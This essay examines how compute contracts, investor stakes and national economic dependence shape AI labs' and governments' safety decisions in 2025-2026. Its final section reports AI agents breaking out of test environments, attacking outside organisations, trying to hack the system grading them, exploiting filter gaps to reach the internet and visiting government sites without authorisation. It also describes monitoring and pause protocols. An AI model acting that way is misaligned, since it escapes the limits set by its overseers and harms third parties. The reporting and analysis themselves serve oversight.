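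The mismatch gives Anthropic a reason to fear bad news about its models even if no government would act on it. If a warning persuaded some customers to try a rival, revenue could fall within weeks, while the payments to Amazon would continue until 2036. Silence carries a similar risk, because customers can leave just as quickly after an accident and might be angrier if they learned that the company had known about the danger.

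### Who loses if the computers stand idle

As long as Anthropic can pay, its shareholders bear the cost of idle capacity and its suppliers still get their money. Others lose money if Anthropic runs out of cash or persuades its suppliers to accept less.

Amazon would then lack a large customer. Anthropic's minimum payments amount to about 19% of the roughly $578 billion in cloud business that Amazon had signed but not yet delivered at the end of September. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that an April filing valued its stake at about $74 billion, and Amazon had agreed to invest up to $20 billion more. If a halt cut the value of that stake by 40%, Amazon would lose about $30 billion even if Anthropic paid every bill on time.

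Amazon invests in Anthropic, which in turn spends money on Amazon's computers. Microsoft and Google have similar relationships with Anthropic. Suppliers often finance their customers, and the practice is not necessarily improper. But a large shareholding in a lab gives a cloud provider a reason to hope that the lab's safety claims are true, when it would otherwise be well placed to judge them independently.

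Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing capacity, but they also compete with it and need capacity for their own models. If Anthropic stopped training, they might be able to use its share themselves, and they could gain from having one less competitor.

Chip suppliers are taking on more of the risk as Anthropic leases equipment directly. Forlini lists $42 billion of potential financing from Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, along with $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. The September draft included about $161.2 billion of equipment leases linked to Broadcom, which had sought $60 billion of debt to pay for its chips.

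Some of the money comes from lenders who never deal with Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were reportedly arranging, though Augment had not confirmed that it had closed. A company created for the purpose would borrow the money, buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The lenders would hold about $31 billion of senior notes and $4.5 billion of junior notes, and Broadcom would partly protect the senior notes if the chips lost too much value.

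If Anthropic stopped paying rent and the chips could earn the lenders only $28 billion, the lenders would be $7.5 billion short. Junior notes normally take losses first, so their holders would lose the whole $4.5 billion. The remaining $3 billion would fall on the senior notes, and Broadcom might have to cover some or all of it.

Apollo and Blackstone manage money for insurers and pension funds, so some of the loss could reach people's retirement savings. The amount would depend on who bought the notes. Anyone with a pension in a broad American share fund is already exposed, because such funds own Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Broadcom.

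If a data centre's tenant stopped paying, the owner of a power plant built for that site might have the fewest other sources of income. Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom last five years, and another company could rent the chips. A gas plant with a 20-year contract depends on one tenant for much longer and can't be moved. Local governments that had counted on taxes from the site would also lose revenue.

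Lenders have more reason, in principle, than shareholders to ask about safety before they put money into an AI lab. Their return is fixed, so they gain nothing extra if the next model succeeds, but they can lose their money if an accident bankrupts the lab. Once they have lent, a long halt to the lab's work also threatens their repayment, so they may prefer reassurance to a thorough investigation.

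### How long an AI chip keeps its value

Companies record the cost of equipment as depreciation, spread over the years they expect to use it. A company that buys $12 billion of chips and expects to use them for six years records a cost of $2 billion a year. If it expects to use them for only three years, it records $4 billion a year, and its reported profit in each of those years is $2 billion lower.

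Companies have to estimate how long the latest AI chips will remain useful, because nobody has used them for six years. In January 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, because AI was making equipment obsolete faster. In the same month, Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the American housing market before 2007, argued that such estimates were far too high. He calculated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that chips it had sold years earlier were still in heavy use.

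Burry had bet against AI companies and Nvidia sells the chips, so each had a financial interest in the answer. A chip can keep running long after it stops being the best one for training. Much of the disagreement is about how much customers will pay for older chips, which depends on how quickly better ones arrive.

A restriction on AI could also force the owner to record an impairment, but American accounting rules don't require one simply because chips are idle. The owner first needs a reason to check, such as a new law or a large change in how it uses the equipment. It then adds up the cash it expects the equipment to bring in over the rest of the equipment's life, without discounting cash that arrives later. Only if the total is less than the recorded value does the owner reduce that value, to roughly what a buyer would pay.

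After two years, the $12 billion of chips have a recorded value of $8 billion. Suppose the owner expects them to earn $3 billion a year for four more years, or $12 billion in all. If a halt stops them from earning anything for one year, the total falls to $9 billion, still above the recorded value, so there is no impairment. If a permanent restriction halves their income, the total falls to $6 billion, and the owner must write the chips down to what a buyer would pay. If that is $5 billion, the charge is $3 billion.

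But if Burry is right and these chips will be obsolete after three years, only $3 billion of income is left at that point. The owner would then have to write down the chips even if governments did nothing. It could blame a safety rule for a loss that was coming anyway, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether the rule had caused it.

Large cloud companies have some protection from these charges because they test equipment for impairment in groups, so idle training chips in a profitable group of data centres may not need a separate write-down. Anthropic rents most of its chips, so their owners would record much of any impairment. However, long leases can also appear as assets in the tenant's accounts and lose value there.

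Executives may care about an impairment even though it moves no cash, because it lowers reported profit and can break the terms of a loan. A chief executive who tells the public that a new class of models is too dangerous to sell will struggle to persuade the auditors that the chips bought for those models will earn as much as before, which makes an impairment more likely.

### Could Anthropic afford to stop for a year?

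If Anthropic had stopped all frontier training on 1 October 2026 and kept selling its existing models, it would have needed less computing power, but it is hard to establish how much less.

Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and $2.4 billion on serving customers, about $12.1 billion in total. Those amounts can't both be for computing alone, because the company's entire expense for computing and infrastructure in those months was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The $9.7 billion probably includes other research costs, such as salaries. If the $2.4 billion was all for computing, about $6.5 billion of the $8.945 billion, or 73%, was left for research.

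If the same share applied to the $70.7 billion due in the following year, a halt would leave up to $52 billion of capacity without its original purpose. The true amount would be smaller, because some research isn't frontier training and some of the computers could serve customers. Anthropic would owe this money even if it kept training, so the $52 billion isn't an extra cost of stopping, but the company would still have to find the cash.

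At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. It reported a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to its financing, which used no cash (Associated Press, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026).

Whether the cash would last depends on this sum:

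**cash left = cash at the start + revenue − payments for computing − other costs**

Third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is about $68 billion a year. Operating costs that quarter, excluding computing and the donation charge, were about $5.7 billion, or $23 billion a year. The cost figure probably overstates the cash Anthropic needs, since companies like this pay staff partly in shares. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, the company would end the year with about $106 billion (132 + 68 − 71 − 23).

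Of the payments that Anthropic expects to make before the end of 2030, about $381 billion would remain for the 39 months after the first year. If these were spread evenly, the second year would cost about $117 billion. The real payments probably rise over time, in which case the second year would cost less.

| Annual revenue during the halt | Cash after one year | Cash after two years |
|---|---|---|
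| $68 billion, the third-quarter rate | $106 billion | $34 billion |
| $34 billion, half the third-quarter rate | $72 billion | −$33 billion |
| Nothing | $39 billion | −$101 billion |

Anthropic could therefore survive a one-year halt, apparently even with no revenue. The table leaves out $14.8 billion of unused credit and the money Anthropic raised when it listed its shares in November. Its figures are also based on Anthropic cancelling nothing. If the schedule includes the SpaceX payments, giving notice on the first day would save about $11 billion over the year.

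A real halt could go worse than the table suggests. Staff might leave, lenders might refuse new credit, and investors who bought shares for growth might not provide more money. These problems would matter most in the second year, when the company might need to raise cash, because it would already have the cash it needed for the first.

So the contracts don't explain why Anthropic would refuse to stop for a year, and growth is a better explanation. If new models would have doubled the year's revenue to $136 billion, a halt would cost the company $68 billion in sales, minus the expenses it avoided by not making them. Shareholders could lose even more, because a long delay might put Anthropic permanently behind. At the $1.5 trillion valuation it expected before listing, a 5% fall would cost them $75 billion, more than the company owes all its computing suppliers for the year.

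For a halt of two years or more, the contracts become a serious obstacle. They also make a later halt more expensive. On these figures, a year without training would leave Anthropic owing $71 billion for computing if the halt began in October 2026, and around $117 billion if it began some years later. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. If it takes several years to reach an agreement with its rivals, Anthropic may by then need its suppliers' consent as well.

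## Governments that depend on AI investment, 2025 to 2026

If each AI lab will slow down only when its rivals do, someone has to make them all slow down together, most likely a government. But governments also have a financial stake in AI. By 2026, AI investment was supporting American growth, and AI shares made up much of Americans' retirement savings. A president who restricted the industry risked taking the blame for a downturn.

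### AI's share of American growth

In May 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been President Trump's chief adviser on AI until March, wrote that AI had accounted for 75% of American economic growth in the first quarter. *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026) shows how to arrive at such a figure. The economy grew at an annual rate of 2%, and investment in information equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of that, or 76%.

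This calculation counts a drug company's laboratory work and a bank's payroll software as AI. It also leaves out the parts of the economy that subtract from growth. Consumer spending contributed 1.08 points in the same quarter, or 54% by the same method, so the two shares add up to 130%. Any such share also varies widely when growth is slow. The same 1.52 points would have been 760% of growth in the last quarter of 2025, when the economy grew at a rate of 0.2%, but only 35% in the third quarter of 2026, when growth was 4.3% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

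Imports are a bigger problem for the 75% figure. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces:

**GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports**

Suppose a company building a data centre spends $70 million on imported chips and $30 million on American builders. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $70 million, so US GDP rises by only $30 million. If the company cancels the project, most of the lost production is abroad.

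For this reason, the economist James Hamilton calls AI's net contribution "more modest" than the investment figures suggest in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). His colleague Menzie Chinn found in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. Chinn's comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs people in the United States, so the total effect was probably still positive.

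Other estimates vary widely. In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, a presentation for the Economic Policy Institute, Josh Bivens estimates that AI capital spending contributed about 0.4% to growth. In a note quoted by Fortune (2025), Deutsche Bank called AI investment "critical to GDP growth" and said the country would be close to recession without it. Pantheon Macroeconomics found that all other private investment was falling.

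AI spending may have caused some of that weakness elsewhere. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) cites reports that businesses in parts of the country couldn't find construction workers because data centres had hired them. Investment in other buildings had been falling since the start of 2025. If AI spending stopped, some of those workers would move to other projects, but not immediately, so a government facing an election in a few months might not benefit.

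### Savings, taxes and public shareholdings

*All chips in!* (2025), a Bank of England staff analysis, uses a list of 30 companies whose profits depend heavily on AI. In October 2025 these companies made up about 44% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, up from 26% in late 2022.

People spend slightly less when their shares fall. Bivens uses a standard estimate that spending drops by two cents for every dollar of lost share wealth, so a loss of $10 trillion would cut spending by $200 billion, or about 0.65% of GDP. Bivens thinks this wouldn't push a healthy economy into recession by itself. If AI investment collapsed as well, the combined loss would be about 1% of GDP, enough for unemployment to start rising. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, was more pessimistic. She calculated in *The Economist* in October 2025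 that a crash on the scale of the one in 2000 would destroy $20 trillion of American households' wealth and take two percentage points off growth.

If American companies stopped buying servers, the federal government would at first collect more corporate tax, because a law of July 2025 lets them deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. With a tax rate of 21%, a profitable company that buys $100 billion of servers can pay up to $21 billion less that year and more in later years. But the federal government depends more on the income tax that people pay on their salaries and share gains. California depends on income tax even more, and in November 2025 the state legislature's budget analysts warned that enthusiasm for AI was inflating the state's income tax receipts.

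Governments' direct stakes are small by comparison. In August 2025 the United States acquired about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. Losing 40% of that purchase price would equal less than five hours of federal spending. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China if the government received 25% of the revenue. Sales of $10 billion would bring the government $2.5 billion, about 0.05% of its annual revenue.

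Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, hold much more relative to their countries' size. Norway's fund had roughly $2 trillion in 2025, and Nvidia and Microsoft were among its largest holdings. Its managers estimated that it would lose about a third of its value if investors lost faith in AI. Funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore have bought shares in the labs directly. These governments don't regulate the labs, but a lab that needs more capital has a reason to keep them happy. Amodei wrote in a memo to Anthropic's staff, which *Wired* published in July 2025, that the hope of further investment could give Gulf investors some soft power.

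### What central banks expect

In October 2025 the Bank of England's staff described how a fall in AI shares could do wider damage, but didn't estimate how much. They thought the risk to the financial system was limited as long as shareholders would bear most of the losses, because losses on shares don't by themselves cause defaults. They expected the risk to grow as companies borrowed to build data centres. They cited a Morgan Stanley forecast that $1.5 trillion of the $2.9 trillion needed for data centres between 2025 and 2028 would come from outside investors and lenders.

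The US Federal Reserve's stability report of November 2026 counted more than $680 billion of new AI-related debt by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to 樊's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a summary in the Chinese financial press. This debt made up about 31% of bonds from financially strong companies outside finance, up from less than 6%. The Fed estimated future leases and guarantees for data centres at about $3 trillion, according to another Chinese account, 财联社's *美联储重磅报告* (2026). The Fed warned that companies could lose more in a downturn than their balance sheets show.

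The people the Fed surveyed for the report mentioned AI more often than any other risk. Some worried about AI-driven cyberattacks, but most of the report's concerns are about AI earning too little money. A safety restriction could cause the same losses, because it would also cut the profits that investors expect. The central banks' warnings therefore give opponents of restrictions a respectable argument. They also show that some officials speak publicly about the risks even when their country depends on AI.

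### What American officials said

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a federal "backstop", or guarantee, could help to finance data centres. She withdrew the remark within hours. Sacks, then still in office, wrote the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said the country had at least five major developers and that others would replace any that failed. Altman responded to the uproar over Friar's remark by writing that OpenAI didn't want government guarantees for its data centres, although in October the company had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. RealClearMarkets' *The AI Investment Boom Is Quietly Entering Mania Territory* mistakenly treats Altman's denial as unprompted and therefore revealing.

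Guaranteeing AI loans would have given the government a much larger stake in the industry than its Intel shares did. Suppose it had guaranteed $100 billion of loans and then halted frontier training over a safety problem. If the idle data centres left lenders $30 billion short, taxpayers would have to cover the loss because of the government's own decision. The administration avoided this conflict of interest by refusing to guarantee the loans.

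Less than three weeks later, on 24 November, Sacks wrote that a reversal of AI investment would risk recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards". Asianet Newsable's *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts* (2025) reports that he was citing a *Wall Street Journal* article. It says the article put AI investment at nearly half of American GDP, but the *Journal*'s figure was for GDP growth. Some readers thought Sacks was preparing the ground for a bailout. He replied the next day that this reading puzzled him and that he still opposed one.

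Sacks was talking about the economy and made no claim about whether AI was dangerous. Trump discussed the two subjects together in September 2026, after Amodei called on companies and governments to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes the first responses from Trump and Sacks. The table also draws on Trump's posts, as reported in Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026), Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) and Porter's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders* (2026).

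| Date | Speaker | On money or rivalry | On the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Sacks | A reversal of AI investment would risk recession | No claim |
| 3 May 2026 | Sacks | Stopping AI progress would be like halting the economy | No claim |
| 13 September 2026 | Trump | "Whoever wins AI, wins" | The warnings are exaggerated |
| 13 September 2026 | Sacks | The labs face lawsuits if their products enable a cyberattack | The labs should slow down if their unreleased models scare them |
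| 14 September 2026 | Trump | Regulation would bankrupt AI companies | AI destroying humanity is a "HOAX" |
| 21 September 2026 | Trump | He won't "stifle Growth" | The warnings are more of a hoax than climate change |
| 5 November 2026 | Trump | AI will make states rich | No claim |

Sacks's two economic remarks are compatible with accepting that AI is dangerous but thinking a slowdown would cost too much. Trump went further and rejected the evidence. In his posts he made the growth argument alongside the denial, as we would expect from motivated reasoning, but the posts don't show that one caused the other. He also used the word "hoax" for the investigation of his 2016 campaign's ties to Russia and for his first impeachment, neither of which involved AI investment.

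Trump left open the possibility of restricting AI. On 13 September he said that "we can put guardrails", and on 21 September he wrote that the Justice Department and other agencies would rein AI in if necessary.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Trump's administration treated an AI model as a threat three months before he called the danger a hoax. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took them offline. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) describes reports that Amazon researchers had found they could get Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and that Amazon had taken this finding to the White House.

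Amazon had a lot to lose by reporting it, since its stake in Anthropic had produced more than half of its record profits the previous quarter. Amazon may have told Anthropic first, according to some reports. But Amazon also sells rival models, and one analyst told Roytburg that a setback for the leading lab didn't hurt Amazon much. The episode shows that a large investment doesn't guarantee an investor's silence, at least when the investor also has competing interests.

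Anthropic disputed the danger, calling the vulnerabilities minor and saying that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones. Dozens of security executives signed a letter that called the ability to find such flaws a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. The government had also been in an earlier dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models, and had blacklisted the company in March. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, celebrated the June order by posting that his department had thrown Anthropic out "forever".

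The order also did little economic damage from the government's point of view. Most customers who lost Fable could buy a model from OpenAI or Google, so national investment would hardly change. Sacks had argued against a bailout on the same grounds, that the economy can spare any one AI company. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the models returned on 1 July. The government had accepted a loss for Anthropic's shareholders, but a slowdown of the whole industry would have put a much larger part of the economy at risk.

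### Ideology, China and voters

Sacks's reply to the labs in September helps to show whether economic dependence or a dislike of regulation motivated him. He told them to "go ahead" with a voluntary slowdown and to stop pretending they needed permission. If he had mainly feared for the economy, a voluntary slowdown should have alarmed him too, because it would also reduce investment. His reply fits an objection to government rules, but he may also have doubted that the labs would slow down, in which case he risked nothing by approving.

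The administration's policy also predates the economy's dependence on AI investment. Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025, before economists began to say that AI investment was keeping the country out of recession. In December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws. Fortune (2026) reports that the order said companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". AI investment gave the administration another argument for its existing policy, and may have made that policy harder to abandon when the evidence of danger grew.

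Trump and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, both cited competition with China as their reason for refusing a slowdown. The argument has some merit, because an American pause would do little good if Chinese labs carried on. But it is hard to reconcile with the decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The administration argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while critics replied that they would help those companies catch up. Nvidia's sales explain the decision more simply than rivalry with China does, so the decision is some of the better evidence that commercial interests influenced the policy.

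However, most Americans opposed data centres in their area, and Porter reports that Democrats in Nevada, Texas and Ohio won in November after campaigning against the centres and promising tighter rules on AI. Fear of a crackdown then cut the value of American shares by more than $2 trillion in a day, according to NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026). Trump told voters that their retirement accounts had fallen and blamed the Democrats. By Bivens's rule, a permanent loss of $2 trillion would reduce spending by $40 billion, or about 0.13% of GDP, so the fall's political effect may have been larger than its economic one.

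Public opinion helps explain the Democrats' plans for new laws, but not Trump's refusal to slow AI, which defied it. But people who object to a data centre because of their electricity bills may not accept that AI could escape human control, and a law that satisfied them might not restrict frontier training.

### The United States and the European Union

The European Union has no lab on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic, so it would lose fewer jobs and less investment if they were restricted. It has also been more willing to investigate them. By mid-October 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Both had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. On 4 December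 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year, the largest fine would be about $2 billion. A ban on sales would hurt Anthropic more, but European businesses would lose access to its models. So far the EU has only asked questions, which has very little downside for it. Some lawyers also argue that the law exempts the kind of research in which the escapes happened.

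Financial exposure could explain why Washington has done less than Brussels to regulate AI, but so could other differences between them. The Commission proposed its AI law in 2021, when AI investment was small everywhere, and it had already been regulating American technology companies for years. A lack of AI investment can also make a government lenient. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the law's rules for high-risk systems, partly to help European companies compete, and the delay became law in July 2026.

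California's budget probably depends more on AI than any other large American government's, but in September 2025 the state passed a law requiring frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophes. He said the bill could give people a false sense of security because it covered only the largest models. Like BP in the 1990s, California publicly acknowledged a danger well before it would accept the more expensive measures against it.

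## What AI companies did with costly evidence in 2026

The American government mostly let companies decide what to do about dangerous systems, apart from its June order against two of Anthropic's models. OpenAI and Anthropic faced that decision several times in 2026. Both published evidence that critics could use against them. Early in the year, Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop training. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice.

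### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards needed at each level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and sets public safety targets that the company doesn't treat as binding.

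The old rules had become hard to apply to biological risks. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time one finished. As a precaution, Anthropic had added the safeguards in uncertain cases. In May 2025 it turned on a stricter set, mainly against chemical and biological weapons.

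Anthropic said those safeguards came at a reasonable cost, but the next levels would have been far more expensive. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called the security needed against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". The company had therefore acted on uncertain evidence when doing so was affordable, and it withdrew the promise before keeping it became expensive. Financial pressure would produce this pattern, but Anthropic blamed the ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone.

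The last of these reasons, that the safeguards are hard to build, doesn't justify abandoning the promise, because the old policy required a company to stop if it couldn't build them. The argument about rivals has some force, since in Gan's model a lab that slows down alone gets only part of the benefit. Semafor quotes an executive who made this argument to *Time*, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

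Bénabou's model supports setting rules before bad news arrives, which is an argument against the new policy. A board member defended the policy as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", but Ulysses had his crew tie him there because he expected to change his mind when he heard the Sirens.

The revision also made Anthropic more open by introducing risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Those reviews later produced the year's most detailed criticism of the company. Anthropic kept changing the rules, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July.

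### OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described them as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical under its own rules.

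OpenAI explained its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the attack, it had stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication, as were many other experiments that did not yet meet its new security standards.

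OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no dollar figure. It said that monitoring what its models do adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for this. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

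The attack had a victim outside the company, so OpenAI couldn't have expected to keep it secret, and admitting it probably did little to raise the chance of new restrictions. The evidence about Astra is more informative because it came from inside the company. OpenAI also volunteered that its earlier monitoring hadn't covered every run in which models used tools, which potential plaintiffs would want to know.

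The pause didn't keep Astra off the market for long. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had launched it as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. Customers used it so heavily that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save computing power for existing ones. A company loses less from a training pause if it can use the idle computers to serve customers it would otherwise turn away.

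Anthropic said in August that it didn't need to slow down. But it also reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had escaped, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Two companies that the models had affected didn't know until Anthropic told them. Anthropic could have stayed silent, so its disclosure is better evidence of honesty than OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused some training it considered non-essential. By mid-September, Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down.

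### A second pause and a withheld model

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to look up information found a gap in the filters around its test environment and used it to contact a public chatbot. It had already tried and failed to reach a search engine directly. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. No one appears to have been harmed, but OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models. It disclosed this on 25 September. 北京商报 reports that ChatGPT and the paid service for developers kept running as normal. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the pause ended on 1 October.

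OpenAI's pause in training its latest models was its second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company had also disclosed that its agents had visited government websites without authorisation.

OpenAI decided never to restart the training run that had produced the escape. The run's rewards already penalised this kind of behaviour but hadn't prevented it, so the company planned a new run with more safeguards. In the escalation experiments, people who had paid for a failing project often put more money into it. OpenAI abandoned its run instead, though 北京商报 doesn't report how much it had cost.

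On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Otago Daily Times headline *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) suggests a cancellation, while Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported a delay. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI needed to weigh that ability against the risk that the model would act without authorisation.

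Customers also pay for persistence in an agent, so OpenAI was giving up something it could have sold. But it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and in a November post about protein design it reported results from a successor, GPT-6.2. Holding back an update for a few weeks costs much less than withdrawing a flagship product. The timing was also convenient, because AI executives were due at the White House the next day to discuss their companies' accountability. OpenAI had reason to look responsible that week, but its own researchers were also worried about the model, so the convenient timing doesn't make the safety concern false.

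### What METR could and couldn't publish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, spent much of the autumn studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps build a stronger one, a lab may have less time to notice a problem before the next one arrives. Admitting to a large speed-up would make regulation more likely, and the details would be valuable to competitors.

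In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version, which METR read, was less definite. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but said that more than two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

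At 1.97 times the old speed, a lab makes 23.6 months of progress in a year, compared with 24 at exactly twice the speed. The public statement that the figure was below two was true, and a reader who took it to mean "almost two" would have been off by less than two weeks of progress. But a reader could also have guessed 1.2, which would mean 14.4 months. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

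METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement does not amount to an accusation of concealment, since Anthropic itself gave METR the private report. METR had also reviewed the previous risk report in May, and updated that review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

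Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report somewhat improved his opinion of Anthropic, because it contained alarming information that the company hadn't been obliged to reveal. His view depended on Anthropic not having left out the worst of it.

METR published a second document on the same day, 5 November, covering the period up to October. Most of its team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributed about 80% of the increase to help from AI, though this too was very uncertain.

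METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers where a redaction mattered. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but gave the same reason and said the details were also commercially sensitive.

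AI companies have both commercial and safety reasons to redact the same information. Suppose Anthropic has found a way to train models in half the time. Outsiders need to know this to judge the danger, but competitors could use it to train models faster. Ding's model of warnings predicts that a lab with a valuable lead will keep such evidence to itself, even if it cares about the danger.

An earlier METR review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined Anthropic's claims about whether its models might act against their operators. Anthropic had the right to block the whole review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions. This suggests that the company was more protective of its methods than of its reputation. But the review was less extensive and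 used only the internal risk report, so it probably contained fewer trade secrets.

Showing the evidence to people who don't build AI would test Anthropic's explanation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the evidence. If Anthropic fears only its competitors, it should have little objection to a confidential hearing. Until something like that happens, the public depends on METR's judgement, and METR itself thought readers had to rely on it too much. Mills reported in September that some people distrust evaluators because they have close ties to the industry and share some of its funders.

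On 10 November, five days after METR's findings, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Ajeya Cotra of METR had gone further and written that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

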